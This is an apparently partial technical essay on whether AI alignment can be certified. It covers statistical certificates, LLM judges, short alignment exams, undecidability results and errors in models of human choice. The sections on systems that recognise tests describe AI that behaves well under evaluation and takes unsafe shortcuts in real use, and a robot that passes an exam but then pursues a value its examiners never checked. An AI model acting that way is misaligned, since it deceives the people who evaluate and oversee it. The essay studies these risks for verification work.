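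The method needs a few hundred outputs of known quality. Some are used to train a predictor of whether an output is acceptable, and the rest to calibrate it. For each new output, the method counts the unacceptable calibration outputs that the predictor scored at least as highly. If there are 3 among 199, the new output's p-value is (3 + 1)/200 = 0.02. A standard procedure for multiple tests then sets the cut-off. With 100 new outputs and a limit of 5%, it certifies k of them if k have p-values of 0.05 × k/100 or less. Forty outputs with p-values of 0.02 or less would therefore qualify.

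On trivia questions, at a 5% limit, the method certified about half of the acceptable answers from the language model LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from another, OPT-13B, whose answers were unacceptable about half the time. Gui and colleagues also tried trusting each model's own confidence in its answers, but this exceeded the limit because the models were overconfident.

Human judgement played a smaller part in these experiments than readers might expect from the word "alignment". A trivia answer counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. For chest X-rays, software called CheXbert extracted 14 yes-or-no findings from both the generated report and a radiologist's report, and the generated report counted as aligned if at least 12 matched. It could therefore be wrong about two findings, including a dangerous one, and still count as aligned. Gui and colleagues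 acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluations and suggest using human labels.

Those labels are expensive, so developers often ask another language model to judge. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits how often such a judge disagrees with people. The judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and its verdict is accepted only if its confidence after averaging the two results reaches a threshold. A set of human preferences is used to choose that threshold. For an error limit of 10%, each correct accepted verdict on this set adds 0.1 to a total, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. If 500 verdicts are accepted, at most 49 can be wrong.

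The measured error rates were 9.7% to 9.9% on three collections of human preferences, within the limit of 10%. Badshah and colleagues removed ties, so the results don't cover cases in which people had no preference. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability. A judge with this error rate is too unreliable for strict certificates. An inspector could not certify a failure rate of one in 1,000 from 3,000 verdicts of no failure if up to a tenth of them may be wrong.

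### Learning to pick an acceptable answer

If sampling shows that a system fails too often, its developer might collect more judgements and use them to improve it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies whether this can work without already having a good estimate of the reward. In its setting, a model produces several candidate answers to each prompt, and a learner has to pick an acceptable one. People have labelled the candidates for some earlier prompts as acceptable or unacceptable.

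The answer depends on the collection of reward functions the learner considers possible. If exactly one answer in each of d pairs is acceptable, there are 2ᵈ ways to assign the acceptable answers. When the collection contains a function for every assignment, the learner can infer nothing about some pairs from judgements on the others. The collection's alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can become arbitrarily reliable with a finite number of judgements if and only if this dimension is finite.

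The method learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among candidates. If it correctly judges every pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, each acceptable answer beats all the unacceptable ones. An unacceptable answer can beat only other unacceptable ones, so every acceptable answer finishes ahead of it. If the original model gives an acceptable answer at least 20% of the time, the theorem requires 19 candidates per prompt to reach a failure rate of 5%. With an alignment dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, about 94,000 labelled prompts are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

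A learner can succeed at this without knowing what people find acceptable. Suppose a household accepts each dish up to some level of spiciness, which differs from dish to dish. A system that first learns to predict yes-or-no verdicts has to guess the limit for a dish it has never seen judged, and may then choose a version that is too hot. Choosing the mildest version always works if at least one version is acceptable. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar example to show that learning yes-or-no rewards first and optimising them afterwards can fail even where learning is possible. They leave open whether learning graded scores would solve the problem.

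The theorem's assumptions are demanding for a certificate. The true reward function has to belong to the collection, the labels must contain no mistakes, and every answer must be either good or bad. Hanneke and colleagues list learning from ordinary preferences between two answers as an open problem. An inspector can still test the resulting system without these assumptions by having people judge a fresh sample of its choices.

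### Harms and benefits that judges miss

The bounds so far treat an output as acceptable if the judges accept it. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a record of zero adverse events means little unless we know how thoroughly the researchers looked. If judges notice only a share q of failures, the limit of 3/n becomes 3/(qn). If they notice half, 3,000 trials with no reported failures support a limit of only one in 500. The inspector could estimate q by planting bad orders in the sample, but this would only measure how well judges detect the kinds of failure she thought to plant.

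For some harms q is zero. A judge who sees only a basket of groceries can't tell whether the assistant has passed on the family's address, or has gradually moved the family to more expensive brands over a year. Collecting more of these judgements can't put a limit on such harms. The inspector would need other evidence, such as network logs or a year of receipts.

A failure rate also counts ordering the wrong yoghurt the same as ordering nuts for someone with a nut allergy. Conformal risk control allows the inspector to give severe failures more weight, but she then needs a larger sample. If ordering nuts counts as 1,000 ordinary failures, the "+1" in the formula becomes "+1,000", and she needs at least 19,999 judged orders to certify an average loss of at most 0.05 per order, even if none of them is bad. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead aims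 to use machine scores to limit the average human toxicity score among the worst responses. In its experiment, however, a toxicity model takes the place of the human annotator, and the machine scores come from a retrained version of the same model.

Judges could also assess benefit more directly by comparing the assistant's basket with the one the household would have bought itself. The inspector could then certify that the household prefers its own basket in at most 5% of weeks. Even that certificate would not show that the assistant helps on average. If the assistant makes 95 weeks in 100 better by one point each and the other five worse by 40 points each, the household loses about one point a week on average.

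## Can a finished system be tested for alignment?

Sampling needs thousands of judged cases because it assumes nothing about how a system makes its choices. A driving test can take less than an hour because the examiner assumes that a learner who stops at three red lights will also stop at the fourth. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar test for AI systems, with a short, fixed list of questions that determines whether any given system passes. In most of their results, the human tester knows her own reward function. Where she doesn't, they use Bayesian methods to estimate it from her choices.

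### What a pass has to mean

Brown and colleagues call a policy π ε-value aligned if, from every situation s,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

where V*(s) is the most that any policy could earn from s onwards by the person's reward function, and V(s) is what π would earn. The left-hand side is the policy's regret when it starts from s. Because the condition covers every situation, it is stricter than the sample grocery certificate, which limits average regret. An assistant that copes badly only when the supermarket's drivers are on strike could satisfy the certificate without being ε-value aligned.

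An exam's false-pass rate is the probability that a system passes although its regret exceeds ε somewhere, and its false-fail rate is the probability that an ε-aligned system fails. Brown and colleagues define the ideal exam as the shortest one that keeps both rates below chosen limits for every system that might take it. False passes are the greater risk to the household, while false fails mostly hurt the developer.

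### Two questions on an island

To keep the exam short, Brown and colleagues assume that the system is rational, meaning that it always picks the best actions according to some reward function R′, which may differ from the person's. This assumption alone doesn't rule out any system, because every policy is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere. But it lets the examiner generalise, because she can learn about R′ from the system's answers, and R′ determines what the system will do in situations she hasn't asked about. They also assume that R′ is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's reward function.

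One of their examples is an island on a grid, with white cells for land, blue cells for water and a green cell where the walk ends. The person scores green at 50, each white cell at −1 and each blue cell at −50. A robot has its own three weights, w′, and the examiner wants to know whether every policy that is best by w′ is also best for the person. She can construct the exam in four steps:

1. In each situation, sort the possible actions into those that are best by the person's reward function and those that are worse.
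2. For each best action a and worse action b, compute the feature totals Φ(a) and Φ(b) that would follow if the robot took that action and then did what is best for the person.
3. Require the robot's weights to favour the better action: w′·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.
4. Delete every requirement that the others already imply.

Any robot whose weights w′ meet these requirements is exactly aligned, with ε = 0. Under w′, changing any action in the person's best policy can't improve it, so that policy is also best for the robot. Every action that is worse for the person is also strictly worse under w′, so no policy that is best for the robot includes one.

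The inequality has to be strict. A robot with three zero weights would satisfy a version with "at least zero", even though it would have no preference between swimming and walking.

Two questions are enough to test the robot on the island. Each asks it to choose between two paths. The first checks that it prefers finishing the walk to crossing more white cells, and the second that it prefers crossing white cells to crossing blue ones. A robot that scored water at −500 would give the same answers and pass, as it should, because it would take the same routes as a robot with the person's weights. The exam is short partly because the examiner doesn't need to find the robot's exact weights.

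### Six questions, and a pilot with real people

Brown and colleagues also tried the idea in a driving simulator with an examiner who can't write down her reward function. She compares pairs of short drives, and a computer estimates her reward function from her answers. The computer then discards the comparisons in which the estimated difference in reward is below ε, removes redundant ones and uses the rest as the exam.

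With a simulated person as the examiner, the best exams classified every system correctly, including one with only six questions selected from 100 comparisons. However, the systems were just sets of reward weights, and each counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on every sufficiently clear comparison in a pool of more than 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that six questions can replace a much longer list, but it did not measure the systems' regret.

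The pilot with real people, who were the researchers themselves, reached 72% accuracy at the best setting of ε. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because they had adjusted the collection of systems so that about half were aligned. They labelled a system as aligned if the drive it rated best looked reasonable to them. They acknowledge that this was unjustified, because one drive doesn't show what the system would do in situations it never reached. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that a short exam works when the examiner is human.

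### Two environments that stand in for all others

An exam for one environment may not apply in another. But Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to cover all environments with the same situations and reward function, if the examiner can build any environment and see the system's whole policy in each.

Suppose we score outcomes from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and the household scores frozen fish at 78. In the first environment, the assistant can keep serving frozen fish forever or take a gamble. The gamble has a 75.5% chance of leading permanently to the best outcome, and otherwise leads permanently to the worst. An assistant that shares the household's preferences keeps serving the fish. In the second environment, the chance of the best outcome is 80.5%, and the same assistant gambles. An assistant that makes both choices must score frozen fish between 75.5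 and 80.5.

The two environments contain a similar gamble for every other outcome between the worst and the best. An assistant that passes both therefore scores every outcome within 2.5 points of the household's score. At worst, it overrates what it chooses by 2.5 points and underrates the best alternative by 2.5, so its regret averages at most 5 points per step in any environment with these outcomes.

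This result doesn't require the system and the person to share features. It also avoids the problem that behaviour in one setting may not reveal what someone would want in another, because the examiner knows the right answers and can design environments that test them. Although the exam uses only two environments, she has to check 1,996 choices if there are 1,000 possible outcomes. She will also fail some good systems, such as one that scores frozen fish at 82 and everything else correctly, even though its regret can't exceed 4 points per step. The proof doesn't cover a system that is indifferent between all outcomes, which could make the right choices by luck.

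Nobody can build a real kitchen in which one decision settles every later dinner, so an examiner would have to describe the gambles to the assistant and ask what it would do. The result would then also depend on whether the assistant answers truthfully.

### When the system is not the ideal candidate

The island exam also depends on the robot truthfully reporting which path it prefers, and on the robot and examiner judging paths by the same features. A robot that also likes shells could pass an exam with no shells on its paths, and later wade into the water to collect some. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can increasingly detect when their features can't explain what a person wants, and ask for help. That helps when the robot's list of features is missing something the person values, but here shells are missing from the examiner's list, and her own behaviour gives no hint that the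 robot values them.

An examiner who doesn't trust what a system reports can watch what it does instead. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can verify alignment exactly. Their proof uses a robot that moves at random. If the examiner watches ten moves, each with four options and only one correct, the robot passes about once in a million attempts. More observations reduce the chance of a false pass, but never to zero.

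Small error rates are still achievable with the sample sizes given in the previous section. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing the situations in which to watch the robot. These methods pass every aligned system, but they sometimes pass a misaligned one too.

### Systems that recognise the test

The random robot at least behaves the same way whether or not anyone is examining it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that may not, and proves a theorem about them from three assumptions:

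1. The examiner sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. Systems can respond to clues about whether they are in a test, such as a typical format or an unusual mix of requests.
3. At least two different systems behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in others.

Suppose two systems produce each possible set of results on a behavioural test with the same probability. No analysis of the results can then favour one system over the other, so the test can't tell them apart, even if one is aligned and the other isn't. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

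The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which would lead to it even without any clues. The clues explain why more testing may not help. A random sample of ordinary use would eventually expose a system that fails in 1% of cases. Tests would take much longer to expose a system that fails only when it detects no sign of a test, and might never do so. The sample certificate does not account for this danger, because its assumption (d) is that the assistant behaves in use as it behaved under test.

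In a toy simulation, Santos-Grueiro compares two programs that have to cross a field of lava. One is always careful, while the other is careful when it detects plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Every test layout had guardrails, and across 100,000 runs the careful program failed in 0.009% of cases and the other in 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the careful program failed in 0.024% of cases and the other in 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates with a small language model that current systems can behave differently in tests than outside them.

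A system can behave better in tests than in use without intending to deceive anyone. It may have learned to rely on something that is always present in tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after training on texts that describe how evaluations work. This suggests that familiarity with tests can inflate a safety score, though it doesn't show how large the effect is in products people use.

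### How well would the disguise have to work?

An examiner could try to make tests look exactly like real use. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how much behaviour can then differ:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of behaviour. I is the amount of information that the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used, when both are equally likely. In the units of this formula, I is about 0.69 if the observations settle the question with certainty, and an I of only 0.005 still allows a difference of 10 percentage points.

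We can also express the limit as how often the best possible guesser, seeing everything the system sees, could tell tests from real use. Chance alone would give 50%. If the guesser were right 51% of the time, the probability of any behaviour could differ between tests and real use by at most 2 percentage points. That may be good enough for a certificate that limits bad orders to 5%, but it is useless for one that limits them to one in 1,000, because a system with a perfect test record could still fail in 20 cases per 1,000. To keep the possible difference to one in 1,000, the guesser must be right no more than 50.05% of the time.

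An examiner can measure how well a particular guesser tells tests from real use, but a later system may notice clues that her guesser missed. Differences in the requests themselves are also clues, so she would do better to copy requests from real use.

She doesn't need to disguise her tests if she checks a random sample of the assistant's real orders. But the household then bears the consequences of any failures she finds.

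Behavioural tests can find failures and measure performance in the tested setting. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless or that a system that passes is probably deceptive. The theorem does not necessarily apply to systems too simple to react to context.

### Why reading the program does not settle it

An inspector who has the assistant's program is not limited to watching it. Suppose she wants a certifier, a second program that reads any assistant's code and always says correctly whether the assistant will ever order nuts. A classic argument shows that nobody can write one:

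1. Suppose that such a certifier exists.
2. A programmer writes an assistant that contains a copy of the certifier and runs it on the assistant's own code.
3. If the certifier's answer is "never orders nuts", the assistant orders nuts. If the answer is "orders nuts", the assistant shuts down.
4. Either answer is wrong, so the certifier doesn't exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to explain how Rice's theorem applies to AI. Under the theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) stresses that the theorem does not cover properties of the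 code itself. For example, an algorithm can check whether a program's code contains the word "nuts", but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will order nuts.

Rice's theorem leaves open whether a certifier could be right about one of the two answers. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies this for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper may search for as long as it likes, but it has to back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The results differ between three kinds of rule:

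| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

A recording of a program performing a forbidden action proves a violation, but no recording can prove that the program will never perform it, because the next step might be the forbidden one. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

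Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record can establish that the system complied. Such a record can show that a system "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never orders nuts", because it could still order them later. Inspectors with a choice should therefore prefer rules that a system complies with by visibly doing something.

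Any reliable checking procedure also fails to approve some safe programs. Suppose a program searches for proof of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds any. A reliable procedure can never approve this program, because the approval would count as proof and trigger the misbehaviour. The program therefore searches forever and is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that such a program need be only slightly longer than the checking procedure.

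### Time limits and typical programs

The sample certificate covers one year of orders, so an inspector could in principle check every possible year. A time limit makes all three kinds of rule decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. In the worst case, then, reading the code can be no faster than running it. For a machine with m bits of memory, a full check may take on the order of 2ᵐ steps, which is infeasible even for a few hundred bits.

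Programs that cause this much trouble seem to be rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for 64 steps missed only two of the programs known to be unsafe, and 128 steps missed none. But a trained AI system isn't a random program. Its developers have usually selected it partly because it passes tests, and this could favour systems whose failures the tests don't reveal.

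### Accepting only what can be checked

A certifier doesn't have to give a verdict on every program. Melo and colleagues point out that the impossibility concerns arbitrary programs, and that developers can choose to build systems whose properties are provable. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of certifiable systems.

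According to Pérez-Acle, the gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. The gatekeeper turns away safe programs that aren't on the list, which is acceptable if nobody is entitled to have them admitted. Operating systems already do this with the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to the core of the system only if it can prove the extension safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with a proof that the recipient can check.

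The reply is convincing as an answer to Rice's theorem, but it doesn't make modern AI systems easy to check. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so an inspector could in principle try every input. But there are about 10³⁰ possible images of just 100 black or white pixels. An agent that calls such a network repeatedly may never stop unless its designers limit the number of steps. Großmann notes that for a common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. For one simplified class of transformers, the design behind language models, checking is harder still. These are worst-case results, and Großmann acknowledges that particular systems and properties may be much easier to check.

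Melo and colleagues suggest a more practical design that puts a filter around the system. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it is known to accept, so the resulting system always satisfies the judge. This works well for a €150 spending limit, which a line of code can check. For benefit, the judge would again be an estimate of what the household wants, and Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

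Gumbau Mezquita objects that proofs about one fixed, finite system no longer apply once the system modifies itself. He shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. This is a serious problem for a certificate meant to cover a system that keeps learning. The sample certificate avoids it by covering only version 3.2 without updates, so every new version needs a new inspection. A certifier could also extend Melo and colleagues' reply to cover modifications, permitting only those that provably preserve the property.

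### Looking inside

Inspectors may still learn something from the internals of a system that wasn't built to be checkable. Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a system's internal states, such as the activity of its artificial neurons, as well as its answers. Inspectors could then use the recordings to distinguish two systems that give the same answers in a test but compute them differently. They could also check whether a system's internal computation stays the same when they remove the signs of a test.

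Finding an internal difference between two systems doesn't show which one is aligned, because two equally good assistants could also compute their answers differently. The inspector has to know what the internal patterns mean. Santos-Grueiro describes the link between internal features and robust alignment as an open problem and doesn't claim that present tools can support strong guarantees.

Test recordings also show only what the system computed during the test. If a cue from real use would trigger different behaviour, the recordings may contain little trace of it. The system's complete code and weights determine how it would respond to that cue, so an inspector who has them has all the information about the system itself. She still has to work out what they imply, which is the computational problem Pérez-Acle describes.

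To use internal evidence in a certificate, an inspector would need to know how often her method misses a system that behaves differently in use than in testing. She could estimate this on systems that researchers have deliberately built to behave this way, but a system produced by ordinary training might hide the difference in another way. Planting bad orders to test human judges has the same weakness.

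## What if people do not choose as the model assumes?

Every guarantee that infers preferences from choices depends on a behavioural model, and people often choose for reasons the model leaves out. Even a full inspection of an assistant's code may not reveal those reasons. In the scheduling example, the inspector inferred from the user's choice of plan A over plan B that his weight on saving time, p, was at least 0.4, and she certified plan C with a regret of at most 0.4. Suppose he chose A only because the software had preselected it, and p is 0.2. Plan B is then the best of the four, with a score of 2.6, while C scores 1, so C's regret is 1.6, four times the certified limit.

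More data of the same kind would make this worse. Suppose the user accepts the ticked plan ten weeks in a row, and the inspector allows for slips by using a Boltzmann model with β = 1. Under that model, someone with p = 0.2 picks A over B 27% of the time, so the chance of ten such choices in a row is about 1 in 500,000. The inspector would therefore almost rule out p = 0.2, the true value. This happens because the model treats slips as independent, while the default pushes the user towards the same plan every week.

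### Which departures the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a wrong behavioural model still gives the right answer. Suppose the inspector assumes model f, but people actually choose according to g. If their true reward function is R*, she observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R̂ that would produce the same policy under her own model:

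f(R̂) = g(R*)

Her model is robust to this mistake if every R̂ that satisfies the equation is equivalent to R*. Equivalent can mean that the two functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies identically. The results cover optimal choice, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy, a model related to Boltzmann choice in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.

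| Assumed model | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if it is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if it is right |
| Boltzmann | People sometimes take every action, but take the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the size of the bonus is wrong |

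The Boltzmann model allows for many more mistakes than the assumption of optimal choice. A household can make mistakes in any pattern, and the inspector will still find its best policy as long as the household's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. A default can break this condition. For example, the user with p = 0.2 takes A more often than B, although B is better for him.

Certifying regret requires more than finding the best policy, and the only error in the Boltzmann model it can withstand is a wrong β. A wrong β multiplies every gap between rewards by the same factor, so the order of the rewards does not change. If the inspector has an estimate of the gap between the worst and best outcomes, she can cancel the error by rescaling that gap to 100 points. But this works only if β is the same in every situation. If a household compares wines carefully but grabs whatever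 bread is nearest, she will mistake its carelessness about bread for indifference and underestimate the regret of an assistant that orders the wrong loaf.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong description of the environment. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that nearly correct values would still give similar rankings, but left the question to later work.

### Small errors in the model

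Skalse and Abate found a year later that this need not be so. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces equivalence with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A model is ε-robust to a mistake if every reward function the inspector might infer is within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that her error could not exceed ε with a correct model, and that her model can explain whatever people do. A small distance matters for a certificate because it limits regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

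If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. The reason is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. Suppose a household discounts at 0.90 a week and the inspector assumes 0.91. Take a reward function that fits the household's behaviour, add 910 points to this week's shopping and subtract 1,000 from next week's cooking. At the inspector's rate the two changes cancel, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so the new function fits equally well. At the household's rate they make shopping 10 points more attractive, and larger changes would widen that gap. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary fairly widely, so an inspector is unlikely to come within 0.01 of the correct rate.

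The same result holds for errors about the environment. In one of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where an attempt to step right leads straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one person gains 1 point for each of these moves, while another loses 1 point for moving straight right and gains 2 for each diagonal. For both, the signs are reversed for moves to the left. The two behave identically on this grid because each averages 1 point per attempted step right. On a dry floor, the first would walk right and the second left. An inspector who is wrong about the floor may therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

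They also prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small errors in the observed policy. With β = 0.1, a household that rates frozen fish 0.4 points above fresh will choose frozen 51% of the time, and one with the opposite preference will choose frozen 49% of the time. The two households' rankings are as far apart as possible, but their behaviour is almost identical. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, because shaping can make a reward function large without changing how it ranks policies.

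This third theorem is less worrying for a certificate whose threshold is in points, since confusing those two households causes an error of at most 0.4 points. Choices that hardly ever vary are a bigger problem for the inspector. If a household picks one basket over another 99% of the time, the model implies a gap of 46 points, and at 99.9% it implies a gap of 69, so an error of 0.9 percentage points in the measured frequency can change her estimate by 23 points.

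Limits on rewards also help with the discount rate. If no reward can shift by more than 100 points, the disagreement in the shopping example is at most 1 point for each pair of weeks. For this reason, Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions, but they warn that the set must still contain the true one.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. They measure the error in a behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real choice probabilities, which is zero if the model predicts them exactly. When people choose from a continuous range of options, the model can be arbitrarily close to the person by this measure, yet the squared error in the reward the inspector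 infers can be more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues give an example that amounts to a dial running from 0 to 1. Someone prefers low settings but has an extremely strong bias towards a tiny interval around 1. The inspector has only observed him choosing 1, so she infers that he likes high settings. Because the interval is so narrow, his behaviour as a whole barely differs from what the model predicts. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect precisely the actions in the data.

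Their positive result needs two assumptions: a single reward function best explains the data, and choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the unknown reward. Log-concavity roughly means that once an increase in some reward has made an option less attractive, a further increase never makes it more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The average squared error in the inferred reward θ̂ then has a limit:

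average of (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here θ* is the true reward, and c measures how strong the log-concavity is. The main idea, with plenty of data, is as follows:

1. Under the inspector's model, the true reward explains the data worse than the person's real choice probabilities do. The difference is the divergence.
2. No reward can explain the data better than the real probabilities. The inferred reward therefore fits better than the true one by at most the divergence.
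3. Log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward. That distance can't be large if the loss of fit is small.

The limit is linear in the squared error, so halving the error may require a model with a quarter of the divergence. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a related bound for systems that can't observe everything relevant. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, while another is proportional to the error in the system's beliefs about what it can't observe.

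Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate. This is compatible with the finding that any such error can be serious, because they assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rules out the shaped alternatives that can make the error serious. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They add that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede that uniqueness is a strong assumption, and describe a small grid where log-concavity fails because moving up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between.

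The scheduling example has only one unknown, p, and meets both assumptions if we treat the default as a fixed pull towards the ticked plan. Suppose this pull raises the user's rate of picking A over B from 27% to 35%. The divergence is then about 0.016 and c is about 0.8, so the theorem limits the error in p to about 0.2. The actual error would be 0.08, because the inspector would estimate p as 0.28 instead of 0.2. She would then estimate C's regret as 1.07 instead of 1.6. Even in this favourable case, the error in regret is 0.53, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

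She also couldn't tell from the data that anything was wrong, because p = 0.28 predicts the 35% perfectly. She couldn't calculate the theorem's divergence either, because it compares the model with the person at the true reward, which she doesn't know.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases have the same effect as the contrived one. In three small grid worlds, simulated people walked towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a nearer, smaller reward. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly, and the program had to infer where they were trying to land. In every case, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward.

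In the test with real people, ten demonstrators played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then moved the assumed model towards that policy in stages, starting from near-perfect play. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the model improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inference.

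This is good evidence that log-concavity, or something like it, holds for some natural biases. It doesn't address the objection about uniqueness, because each experiment had only one unknown number. Also, the experiment with real people improved the model by mixing in an imitation of their own behaviour, whereas an inspector improving her model may add a bias that people don't have.

### Options the person never considered

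A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, bigger packet will infer that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

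They simulated this kind of error on four grids, with 24 trials for each type. The loss in the table is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's real options. The best option means the best one on either the person's list or the robot's.

| Robot's list of options | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
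| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every type, but one trial in the last row had a loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, every route open to the person crosses lava, and he takes the least bad one. If every other route on the robot's list is better than the one he took, his choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that he likes crossing lava.

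Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a longer list when in doubt. This makes a complete reversal less likely, but it can make an inspector's estimate seem more precise than it is. Suppose a user of the scheduling software has p = 0.9, sees only plans A and B, and correctly picks A. If the inspector thinks he chose from all four plans, the only value of p that makes A a best choice is 0.5, where A, C and D tie. She would certify D as having zero regret, when its true regret is 1.6. She should instead record which plans the software displayed, although the user may not have looked at all of them.

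### Learning the bias from data

If people make systematic mistakes, an inspector might try to learn the pattern instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a model that treats her mistakes as random can't represent this. A model in which she overvalues immediate rewards might imply that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion could delete her draft so that she could write it again.

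Learning the bias also requires assumptions, because any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and they try two ways of separating bias from preference. In the first, they train a neural network to reproduce how the person plans in tasks where the reward is already known, then use it to infer the reward in other tasks. In the second, they assume that the person is close to optimal and learn the planner and the rewards together.

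Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that approximates it. Better networks may reduce that loss, but the need for tasks with known rewards is harder to avoid. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

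A bias that the inspector already understands is much easier to handle, and can even be useful. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person retreats whichever reward is larger, so the inspector can't tell which one he prefers. An optimist reveals his preference by taking the risk and heading for the reward he wants more.

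The inspector can correct for a known default by changing which plan is ticked. If the user picks A over B 35% of the time when A is ticked and 20% when B is ticked, a fixed pull towards the ticked plan explains the difference. Averaging the two log-odds removes this pull and gives p = 0.2, the true value. But she has to suspect the default before she can run this experiment.

### Allowing for mistakes

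An inspector who doesn't know why people make mistakes can still allow for larger ones. If the user may choose an option up to m points worse than the alternative, a choice of A over B shows only that p is at least (2 − m)/5.

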